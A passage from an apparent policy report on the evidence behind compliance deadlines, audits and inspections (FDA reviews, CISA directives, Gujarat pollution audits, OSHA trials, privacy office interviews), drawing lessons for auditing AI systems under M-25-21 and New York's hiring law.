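Investigators would write 20 reports on accidents at audited factories, and all 20 would describe an audit that failed. The other 1,980 audited factories would get no report. If the government extended audits to every factory, expected accidents would fall to 30, and all 30 would follow an audit.

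The general formula is

share of accidents at audited sites = *p* × *r* ÷ (*p* × *r* + 1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of sites that have an audit and *r* is the risk at an audited site divided by the risk at an unaudited one. In the example, *p* is 2/3 and *r* is 0.5, which gives one half. If only half the factories had an audit, the same one-half share of accidents would mean that *r* was 1 and the audits did nothing. An investigator therefore needs to know how common audits are before drawing any conclusion from how many accidents followed one. Even then, careful companies may choose to have audits, so a low *r* could reflect the companies and not the auditors.

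Warnings have the same problem. Inspectors general fail most large agencies every year, so after a breach at almost any of them, investigators would find an earlier warning to quote. The years of complaints from OPM's auditors are therefore less damning than they look.

Case studies are still good evidence that a particular failure can happen and of how it happens. The Nimrod case alone proves that an independent adviser can approve a safety case without reading it. But case studies cannot show that this is common, and even the formula doesn't help when a mandate covers everyone. California requires every large AI developer to publish a safety framework, so every serious incident at a large developer that obeys the law will happen at a company with a framework, whether the frameworks prevent 90% of incidents or none.

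## Before-and-after studies of fixed deadlines

A new rule usually brings a duty and a deadline, and sometimes money and staff, so any of these could explain a later change in results. To find the effect of the deadline alone, researchers compare decisions made under the same rule just before the deadline and at other times, or study cases where the deadline moved but the rule stayed the same. The most thorough studies of this kind cover new medicines in the United States.

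### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Before 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no binding deadline for reviewing new drugs. That year, Congress required drug companies to pay fees to fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to finish 90% of its reviews on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and twelve months for standard ones. Congress shortened the standard deadline to ten months in 1997. If the FDA missed its goals, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

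In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA rushed to approve drugs just before its review deadlines, and that those drugs were more likely to have safety problems once on sale. FDA officials challenged the finding in the same journal that year. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues re-examined the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), using data on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008.

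There is strong evidence that the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs. The study estimates that if a priority drug was still under review at the start of its sixth month, the FDA was about 17 times as likely to approve it that month under the six-month deadline as before any deadline existed. The ratio was only about 2 in the fourth month and 1.5 in the eighth. When Congress moved the deadline for standard drugs from twelve months to ten, the surge in approvals moved to the tenth month, a shift that the drugs' characteristics don't explain.

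The effect on safety is less certain. Among 337 drugs approved after 1992, the researchers compared those approved in the two months before a deadline with all the others. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were about seven times as high for the deadline group, and the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were about three times as high. But withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% range, worked out from the published standard error, is

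e^(1.93 ± 1.96 × 0.78) ≈ 1.5 to 32

Carpenter and his co-authors suspect the harm happens in the last weeks, when staff settle the label and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about a rush to finish labels at the end of a review.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed the 2012 result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained clear errors. After they fixed both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the 2008 objection, and the FDA has an obvious interest in the answer, but the point about confounding is fair. A drug with clean trial results may be approved in month four, while one that needs a lot of debate is still under review in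 month six. Drugs approved at the deadline could then be riskier even if nobody hurried. However, a real effect could easily fail a significance test when so few drugs are ever withdrawn.

Another study by FDA staff, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), found that little of the easily counted information in an FDA review predicted later safety problems. It concluded that reviewers might not be able to avoid these problems with the data they have. If so, another month of review would not have helped much. But a hastily worded label isn't easy to count, so the study may have missed the harm a deadline does.

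Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in how many got a black-box warning. The comparison tests the whole law, including the money for extra staff, so it doesn't show that the deadlines were harmless, though it is often taken as a rebuttal. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 staff in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of every 100 drugs got a warning before the law. Afterwards, the extra staff bring the rate down to 8% for 70 unhurried drugs, while the rate for 30 rushed ones rises to 15%. The total is 5.6 + 4.5 = 10.1 warnings per 100 drugs, almost the same as before. The average would hide both the benefit of the extra staff and the harm from the deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than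 harm overall, since patients got new drugs sooner.

### Deadlines that nobody set

Regulators also speed up before dates that no law mentions. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that 18.6% of drug approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, when an even spread would give 8.3%. The researchers knew of no year-end quota at any of these regulators, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Approvals also bunch at the end of each month. They rise before Thanksgiving only in the United States and before Lunar New Year only in Asia. The researchers call this pattern desk-clearing.

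Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The study found that drugs expected to come up for decision in December, based on their US application dates, were no more dangerous than the rest, which counts against the objection that harder drugs finish later. December approvals were also no more novel, chemically or biologically.

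Reports of adverse effects are a rough measure, because they depend on how many people take a drug and how many doctors report problems. The researchers estimate that the year-end rush causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug in December instead of February. Abolishing official deadlines would not remove this kind of rush. Among other remedies, the researchers suggest holding year-end approvals for a second look in January.

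### Budgets that expire on 30 September

Most US agencies lose any money they have not committed by the end of the fiscal year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spend 4.9 times as much in the last week as in an average week during the rest of the year. That week accounts for about 9% of the year's spending (4.9 ÷ 55.9), compared with 2% if spending were even.

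The study also found that IT projects bought at the end of the year had substantially worse quality ratings. In the earlier working paper, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) estimated that these projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely to be rated below the central value. That paper also has the study's best evidence that the date is responsible, which comes from one federal agency that is allowed to carry unspent IT money into the next year. Its IT spending shows neither the September spike nor the drop in quality, but a single agency may differ from the others in other ways.

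Poor ratings don't prove that staff bought carelessly. An agency that keeps a reserve for emergencies will spend what is left on projects it had ranked low all year, so staff may have carefully bought projects that were weak ideas to begin with. In that case, more time for the paperwork would change nothing, but letting the agency keep the money would help. In the 2013 paper's model, carrying money over produces a gain of up to 13%.

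### Websites and tracking firms in May 2018

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply on 25 May 2018, two years after the EU adopted it. The law's text did not change that week, so a sudden change then shows the effect of the date, or of the fines that became possible then.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used. These vendors supply services such as advertising and audience measurement, and many collect visitors' personal data. In the week after the deadline, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%, and sites that faced larger penalties made larger cuts. Use of advertising vendors fell by about a quarter, and the only category to grow was privacy compliance software.

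The overall fall in vendors had disappeared by the end of 2018, but Johnson and colleagues found that it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. So a website could remove a dozen trackers in May and restore most of them in the autumn with little consequence, unless regulators were looking at that kind of tracker. Some of the rebound may be legitimate, since a site might hurriedly drop a vendor and restore it after signing a proper contract. A count of vendors doesn't separate these cases from lapses in compliance, or show what any vendor does with the data.

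The deadline also made the vendor market more concentrated, which EU regulators probably did not want. Websites tended to keep the largest vendors and drop the small ones, which raised concentration by 17%, according to the published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*. Facebook and Google gained share.

### Dates for fixing named flaws

The best evidence in favour of deadlines comes from the same US agencies whose security grades were hard to interpret. Since 2015 the Department of Homeland Security, and later its agency CISA, has issued binding directives that require civilian agencies to take specific actions by fixed deadlines. The first gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws that the department's scans found in their internet-facing systems. GAO reported in 2020 that over four years agencies had fixed about 2,500 of some 3,600 such flaws on time (roughly 70%), with a peak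 of 87% in 2017. The department's scanners checked the repairs, so agencies could not meet this deadline with paperwork alone.

A 2017 directive gave agencies a year to adopt a setting that tells other mail servers to reject messages forged in an agency's name. The setting is in the internet's public address records, so anyone can look it up. At the October 2018 deadline, about three-quarters of agencies' domains had it, according to the email security company Agari.

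In November 2021 CISA began publishing a list of flaws that attackers were already using, each with a due date. In 2023 it reported that agencies fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than others, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the deadlines, because a competent administrator would hurry to fix a flaw under attack even without a due date. Much of the speedup may also come from the list itself, which shows busy staff which of thousands of flaws matter.

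The number of reported flaws surged in 2026, partly because AI now finds so many. In June, CISA (2026) replaced its earlier patching directives with one that tells agencies to fix dangerous flaws quickly and put off the rest. The old approach relied heavily on a flaw's severity score, while the new directive goes by the risk in practice (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). Agencies now have 3, 14 or 60 days depending on the flaw, and can leave the least risky until the next system upgrade (VPN Central, 2026, *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*). CyberScoop reported that agencies have three days to patch a flaw that meets all four of the directive's tests, and must also check whether an intruder has already used it. The check matters because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already in the system.

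At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to Paubox, an email security vendor. By specifying which tasks may be late, the directive addresses the complaint that deadlines push out other work.

CISA does use the short deadlines. In October 2026 it gave agencies until that Thursday to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites (DiMolfetta, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, 2026). Attackers were already exploiting the flaws (Federal News Network, *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs*, 2026). CISA's list of exploited flaws has grown much more slowly than the total number of known flaws. By 5 December it held 1,814 flaws with due dates, 75 of which fell in the previous 60 days (0dayNews, *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, 2026). That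 is about 38 a month, compared with an average of 30 since late 2021.

Even so, the workload seems to be slowing repairs. Paubox reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. CISA's dates do not bind private companies, so these figures are weak evidence about agencies and may partly reflect the lack of a binding deadline. The evidence on agencies is mixed. Most of the IRS systems that auditors sampled this year had overdue flaws, and the new directive has no results yet because agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet its timelines.

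### The logging and zero-trust deadlines

Two other federal deadlines had much worse results. One, set by OMB in August 2021, gave agencies two years to reach an advanced level of logging, which means keeping records of network activity so that investigators can trace an intruder. GAO found that by August 2023 only 3 of 23 large civilian agencies had reached that level, and 17 were still at the lowest. Agencies blamed a shortage of staff and technical difficulties. Logging takes a lot of work because an agency has to collect records in different formats from thousands of devices and pay to store them.

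In January 2022 OMB told agencies to meet a set of "zero trust" goals by the end of September 2024. A zero trust network checks every user and device each time instead of trusting whoever is already inside. The goals included stronger logins, complete device inventories and encrypted traffic. A year later the Small Business Administration still fell short on inventories and logins, two of the most basic goals, but it is only one agency and had unusual troubles.

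Both deadlines did some good. Some agencies probably bought logging tools sooner than they otherwise would have, and GAO could identify the shortfall only because OMB had set a date and a required level.

### What the successful deadlines had in common

| Deadline | How specific was the task? | Could outsiders verify it? | How much time? | Could quality fall unseen? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
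| Drug reviews | Decide on one drug | The date at once, the quality years later | 6 to 12 months | Yes | Approvals surged; the safety cost is disputed |
| Year-end budgets | Spend the money | Only the amount | A year | Yes | Worse IT projects |
| GDPR | A broad privacy law | Yes, for the number of vendors | Two years | Partly | A 15% fall that faded within the year, except in advertising |
| Named flaws and email settings | Very specific | Yes, by scanning | Two days to a year | Hardly | Agencies did most of it on time |
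| Logging | Detailed but enormous | Only auditors with access | Two years | Partly | 3 of 23 agencies finished |
| Zero trust | Many goals at once | Mostly not | Over two and a half years | Yes | Basic gaps a year later |

Extra time seems to explain compliance the least. Most agencies failed to meet logging requirements despite having two years, and websites had two years to prepare for the GDPR but still changed abruptly in the final week. If people start only when the date is close, a longer schedule just delays the rush. It may also encourage them to wait if they expect a postponement, like the one companies covered by the EU's AI Act got. Very short deadlines are risky where the work needs judgement. The consumer group Public Citizen calls the one-to-two-month reviews in a new FDA pilot "unnecessarily and dangerously short", but this is a prediction, and nobody has yet measured what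 happens to the drugs.

Outside checking looks more important. A scanner can test whether a server still has a flaw, so a half-finished repair counts as no repair, but an approval letter looks the same whether the review was careful or hurried. The tracking data support this, because the deadline's effect lasted only where regulators kept checking. But the specific tasks in the table are also small and the easiest to check, so six cases can't show which feature matters most.

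The comparison also unfairly favors the patching deadlines, because they faced an easier test. Researchers judged the drug deadlines by what happened to patients years later, whereas GAO and CISA judged the patching deadlines by whether agencies did the task. The drug deadlines succeeded on that easier test too, since the FDA sped up as Congress had asked. A harder test of the patching deadlines would count break-ins. The closest available evidence is not very encouraging, since missing patches were still the most common fault in CISA's own assessments in fiscal 2023.

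M-25-21 includes some tasks that outsiders can easily check and others that are harder to check. Anyone can see online whether an agency has opened a channel for public feedback on an AI system, much as anyone can look up an email setting. It is harder to tell from outside how well an agency tested a system before deployment, as it is with a drug review.

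## Randomised trials of audits and inspections

The studies of deadlines did not settle how much outside checking matters. Researchers can test its effect when organisations are randomly assigned an audit, an inspection or a stricter auditor.

### What a lottery removes

Unlike a regression, a lottery evens out every trait of the organisations compared, measured or not, provided that the groups are large.

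In written testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012), the Berkeley economist David Levine gave an example of a misleading comparison. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, runs a voluntary programme whose members have far fewer injuries than their industries' average. But a firm needs a below-average injury rate to join. If 100 average firms adopted a useless safety method, some would have low injury rates for a couple of years by chance, and only those could join. The programme would then seem to have reduced their injuries.

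Injury data can make inspections look either less or more effective than they are. Inspectors often visit after an accident, so inspected workplaces look unusually dangerous. Injury rates also tend to fall after a spike, so people can credit the visit with a drop that would have happened anyway.

### The auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, created a system of third-party pollution audits. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private firm to audit them every year. The auditors visited in three seasons, sampled the air and water, and filed a report by 15 February of the following year. A factory with no report on file risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

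The state recertified each audit team every two years, limited it to 15 plants a year, and could strike off a firm that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples. Officials assumed the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them.

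Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and used a lottery to put 233 of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
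- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from technical colleges came back unannounced and repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat tests earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also ran repeat tests at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For dust from boiler chimneys, the old-system auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. In the repeat tests, 19% were in that band and 59% were over the limit. The auditors seem to have made up figures that were within the limit but not suspiciously low.

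The table covers all the pollutants that the researchers compared.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A lottery |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit on the repeat test | 55.7% | 61.5% |

By these figures, a clean reading was right at most 66% of the time under the old system (55.7 ÷ 84.5) and at most 92% of the time under the new one (61.5 ÷ 66.9). The true rates would be lower if auditors reported any clean plants as dirty.

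Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported plants as compliant 18 percentage points less often under the new rules, so the new system did not simply attract more honest firms.

About 70% of plants filed a report under either system, and the small differences in each year could easily be due to chance. Both groups had the same deadline. An official who only counted reports would have concluded that the reform had changed nothing.

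The plants also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits, pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. One of the water measures shows the scale. At plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre against a limit of 30, with a standard deviation of 203. If it fell in line with the average for water,

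0.30 × 203 ≈ 61 milligrams per litre

The size of that cut is twice the legal limit, but the average plant would still be more than four times over the limit. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit barely rose in the survey.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be penalised if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings shrank the fall in pollution from 0.21 to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think that the extreme readings were real.

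### Twice the inspections for little change

During the same period, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a second trial with the same regulator, this time on its own inspections (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers attribute this to where the extra inspectors went. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits. The regulator seldom used its harshest penalties on anyone else, so an extra visit to a plant slightly over the limit probably didn't frighten its owner much.

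In the researchers' simulations, inspections that the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a model fitted to the trial, so it is less secure than the trial's main result. Random selection worked badly for choosing which plants to inspect, although it had worked well for assigning auditors. The researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about plants and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The audit reform had improved that information, while the extra inspections mostly just added visits.

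### Safety inspections in the United States

California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in a *Science* paper, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected firms later had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury claim costs. The improvement seemed to last at least five years.

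The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of employers' safety logs because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs. Fuller logs can raise the recorded number of injuries even when no more workers are hurt, much as better monitoring can raise the number of cybersecurity incidents that federal agencies report.

The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment. The estimated effect was a 2.7% rise, with a 95% range from −0.5% to +5.8%. The evidence on sales is much weaker, because the range ran from −8.4% to +8.8%, and a firm would notice an 8% fall.

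Levine told Congress that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000. Most of that is estimated savings on indirect costs, such as lost production, based on a survey of business executives. Savings on injury claims alone were about $33,000 over five years, still well above the roughly $3,400 that a federal inspection cost OSHA at the time.

The same three researchers then studied a much larger federal lottery, in which OSHA randomly picked workplaces to inspect from a pool of 13,251, most with very high injury rates. Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, reports in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, that over that year and the next three, the workplaces picked had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. Inspectors reached only about 80% of these workplaces, so the effect of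 an inspection was nearer 4% (3 ÷ 0.8). If inspections did nothing, chance would still produce a result this large about 7% of the time.

The published version, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, reports a larger reduction in serious injuries, 9% over five years. The longer period probably explains some of the difference. OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces not selected by the lottery, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should. The researchers had estimates that adjusted for this, which is probably another reason for the larger figure. The 4% comes from the analysis they committed to in advance, so it is the safer number to quote, though it is probably a little low.

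Using machine learning, they also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. This helps regulators because injuries are easier to predict than the effect of an inspection.

Studies without random assignment tend to find bigger effects. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled mostly such studies and found that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury. The effect may be larger in some countries, but some of the gap between 25% and 4% or 9% is probably bias that random assignment removes. Among the studies the review added to earlier reviews, the only randomised trial looked at sick leave and found no significant effect.

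### Which parts of the design mattered

The Gujarat trial changed four things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues judged that 473 plants were too few to test the changes separately, and some would be useless alone. For example, if a central fund paid the auditor but the plant still chose the auditor, the plant could keep choosing a lenient one.

The results offer some clues about why auditors became more accurate. The pollution they reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently re-tested also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, presumably because they thought someone might check there too. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since audit firms that earned the extra money at some plants kept misreporting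 at others.

Honest measurement also works better when the results have consequences. In a later Gujarat trial, researchers randomly placed half of 344 factories in a market where they traded permits to pollute. All 344 were already installing sensors that reported their emissions continuously. The factories in the market cut emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the others, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the trials. Since both groups had sensors, the price on pollution seems to have made the difference.

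AI audits share the weakness of the old Gujarat system, in which auditors depended on the organisations they audited, and they lack most of its safeguards. Employers in New York City choose and pay their own bias auditors, whom the city does not certify. Under M-25-21, someone at the same agency reviews each impact assessment. Neither the city nor M-25-21 requires anyone to repeat a sample of the tests. The penalty under M-25-21 is severe, because an agency can lose the system, but the agency itself decides whether to impose it.

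An independent auditing body for AI would therefore need more than a rule against financial ties. To copy the Gujarat trial, it would collect a fixed fee from each company, assign the auditor, have a second team repeat perhaps one test in five, and pay auditors more for accurate work. Repeating a test could be easier for an AI model than for a factory chimney, because the second team can run the same cases on the same version of the model. But the company would have to keep that version and give the second team access to it.

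The lottery may be harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and one could replace another. Far fewer organisations can test the most advanced AI models, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggested assignments longer than a year for such cases. They also noted that auditors in a market with few firms have more reputation to lose, although recent US experience suggests reputation alone doesn't keep them honest without a regulator watching.

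Political support may matter as much as audit design. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, and 3ie, a non-profit that supported the trial, partly credits broad agreement among industry, auditors and officials that the old system was not working. AI companies that are happy with their auditors have less reason to agree that change is needed. The reform is also not guaranteed to last. The trial ran for only two years, and the engineers who repeat the auditors' tests could eventually start colluding with them.

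### Where AI is harder to measure

All these trials had outcomes that could be measured independently. A second engineer can measure a chimney's dust emissions again, and insurers pay injury claims whether or not an inspector has visited. A second auditor can recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratio, but cannot count the good applicants the tool rejected. Better-paid, randomly assigned auditors might therefore report the ratio honestly even though it is the wrong measure.

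Another problem is that M-25-21 sets no common pass mark. The researchers in Gujarat spotted the false reports partly because so many readings sat just under the limit. AI test results under the memo have no common limit to cluster below, so that warning sign is missing. An auditor can also make a result look better without having to state falsely that a system passed.

Trials also need large samples. Even with 13,251 workplaces, the evidence for a 4% fall in injuries was only suggestive, so a handful of frontier AI developers would be far too few. Far more employers use hiring tools, and a regulator with too few staff to check them all could choose some by lottery, as California did, and learn within a few years whether its checks changed anything. The extra inspections in Gujarat suggest choosing only a small share by lottery and sending most inspectors where they expect trouble.

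## Interviews with compliance staff and auditors

When researchers can't run a trial, they can ask the people who do compliance work how they do it. The answers depend heavily on whom they ask.

### Two accounts of the corporate privacy office

Companies set up privacy offices years before AI offices. When the management scholar H. Jeff Smith studied seven US firms in the early 1990s, he found that they had no privacy policy in some important areas and failed to follow the policies they did have.

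*Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) draws on more than sixty interviews from 2008 to 2012, mainly with chief privacy officers whom other experts had named as leaders in the field. The American officers belonged to senior management and could take a concern to the board. They spent about half their time with outsiders such as regulators and advocates. One company had 20 employees who worked only on privacy and 300 more who handled it within their own business units.

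The project grew to five countries and more than 100 interviews. In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan found the strongest privacy management in the United States and Germany, where the law was more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain, which had more detailed rules, tended towards box-ticking. This seems to conflict with Edelman's theory that vague laws invite empty symbols. Bamberger and Mulligan argue that when the law doesn't specify what to do, managers depend on an expert to tell them, which gives the expert power. But Edelman's theory also predicts symbols where enforcement is weak, and American companies faced an active federal regulator, laws requiring them to disclose data breaches, and a curious press, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

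For *Industry Unbound* (2021), Ari Waldman, a law professor and sociologist, spent nearly four years interviewing current and former employees of technology companies, start-up founders, investors and lawyers, and watching teams design products. He found that companies moved budgets away from privacy staff and isolated them in separate departments. Compliance came to mean paper trails, checkboxes and reports that outside vendors had already filled in. In his account, most of the staff sincerely cared about privacy, but their work rarely had more than a marginal effect on the products. Waldman uses Edelman's theory to explain this in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020).

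| | Bamberger and Mulligan | Waldman |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | More than 100 | 125 |
| Main respondents | Privacy chiefs with a reputation as leaders, plus regulators, lawyers and some engineers | Engineers, privacy staff, lawyers, founders and investors, including people who had left |
| When | First interviews 2008 to 2012 | Nearly four years before the 2021 book |
| Where | United States, Germany, France, Spain, United Kingdom | Mostly the US technology industry |
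| What they looked at | The privacy office's rank, staff and place in decisions | What happened to privacy when teams designed products |

The choice of respondents explains part of the disagreement. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 companies have a strong privacy office, and experts name 20 leaders, all from among the 50. A researcher who interviews those 20 will hear about a strong office every time, although 95% of companies lack one. Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledged this and did not intend their results to apply to companies in general. Waldman's sample could lean the other way, because people who have left a company may be more willing to criticise it.

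Geography explains little. Both projects covered the United States, and Bamberger and Mulligan found something like Waldman's box-ticking in France and Spain.

The time between the two projects probably matters, but it is hard to tell in which direction. In those years the EU adopted the GDPR, with its long list of duties and fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. By Bamberger and Mulligan's reasoning, the detailed duties should push companies towards paperwork, while the fines should give privacy officers more power. The German officers they interviewed held a post that the law had long required. *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar* reports that the post gained influence only after regulators raised fines, more countries adopted breach laws and groups such as works councils used both to press companies. M-25-21 relies on agencies' chief AI officers, and the German evidence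 suggests that the post alone won't give them much influence.

The projects probably differ most in what they looked at. A privacy chief can report to the board and direct 300 people while the company's app still collects more data than it needs. Paul Ohm, reviewing Waldman's book for the legal scholarship site Jotwell, describes one way this happens, which Waldman calls the "access trap": privacy staff object only to the worst projects, because those who object to everything lose their place in the discussion. An interviewer may therefore be told, accurately, that the officer attends the important meetings or that the product didn't change, depending on whether the question is about influence or the product.

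Each side also cites a company. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that helped imprison a journalist, Shi Tao. Several years later it fought the US National Security Agency in a secret court over demands for customers' data. The law had not changed, and in an interview with the privacy scholar Solove, Bamberger and Mulligan credited the change to the staff and programmes that Yahoo had built up. They may be right, but members of Congress had also publicly humiliated Yahoo's leaders, which might have been enough. Ohm cites Facebook, which hired four prominent privacy critics after a scandal and, on the early evidence, changed little.

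The two projects agree that a company's support for its own privacy procedures matters. Waldman told the IAPP, the privacy profession's trade association, that the strength of this support was the biggest difference between companies. To settle the projects' remaining disagreements, a researcher could pick twenty products, ask the privacy chief and the engineers separately what the privacy office had changed in each, and then test the products.

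### Officials who praise the law and criticise its metrics

For its 2022 report, GAO asked security officials at all 24 large federal agencies how far FISMA had improved their programmes, which avoided the problem of choosing leaders. Officials at 14 agencies answered "to a great extent" and those at the other 10 "to a moderate extent". Nobody chose "to a minimal extent or not at all" or said that the law had made things worse. Yet inspectors general had rated only 7 of the 23 civilian agencies effective for fiscal 2020.

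The officials gave believable reasons. Officials at four agencies said the law had helped them persuade managers to support security work, as defenders of deadlines would predict. A Labor Department official said the law gave the department the authority to put security first.

Interviewees also described drawbacks of compliance work. An official at USAID, the foreign aid agency, said that FISMA work took time away from managing the firewall and responding to incidents. At the Social Security Administration, an official said that a single employee who missed security training could make the agency non-compliant, so staff had to chase that employee before dealing with bigger risks. The Education Department received its audit findings in October or November, wrote a plan to fix them in December, and faced the next audit in February. Many findings recurred the following year, which would look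 like neglect to anyone who saw only the audit reports.

The answers were much less favorable two years later. GAO found in its 2024 report that 12 of the 24 agencies' information offices and 10 of 23 inspectors general thought the FISMA metrics did not always measure effectiveness accurately. (One inspector general's office could not answer because a contractor does its audit.) Fifteen information offices wanted the metrics to focus more on risk and less on compliance. Fifteen also said the metrics on practical testing, such as penetration tests, set no target, so an agency could report its tests without knowing whether it had done enough.

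These answers are consistent with the ones from 2022, because FISMA may have brought agencies money, staff and authority while its metrics gave a poor picture of the results. Both questions were also easy to agree with. A law has "improved" a programme if the programme would have been somewhat worse without it, and one misleading metric is enough to make the set "not always" accurate.

The officials' views may reflect self-interest, since the law supports their budgets and the metrics produce their bad grades. The inspectors general are more convincing on the metrics because they award the grades and helped write the measures they criticised. They were also less keen on the greater focus on risk that many agencies wanted, with 9 of 24 asking for it. When a Labor Department official proposed that level 3 on the maturity scale should count as effective, most inspectors general who responded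 disagreed. The change would have given many failing agencies a passing grade without any improvement in their security.

### What New York's auditors described

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 auditors and other experts working under New York City's hiring law between July 2023 and January 2024. Few audits were public at the time, and the interviews help explain what went into them.

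The first obstacle was often getting data from the vendor that had built the hiring tool. The law puts its duties on employers, but the vendor usually holds the data. Vendors cited confidentiality agreements or offered limited access, and one auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get enough data for a proper audit.

Some employers had no usable data. One had never recorded applicants' gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male. Others thought a company could not be biased if it didn't collect data on ethnicity. Auditors said that applicants' race or gender was still being guessed from their names, although the city's rules forbid it.

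The auditor who had fought with vendors also said that the city's guidance had almost nothing on how to choose the data. An auditor acting in bad faith could pick rows that gave excellent results. For example, an employer might use a tool for two jobs, with 100 men and 100 women applying for each.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 | 45 | 0.9 |
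| Job B | 50 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 0.7 |

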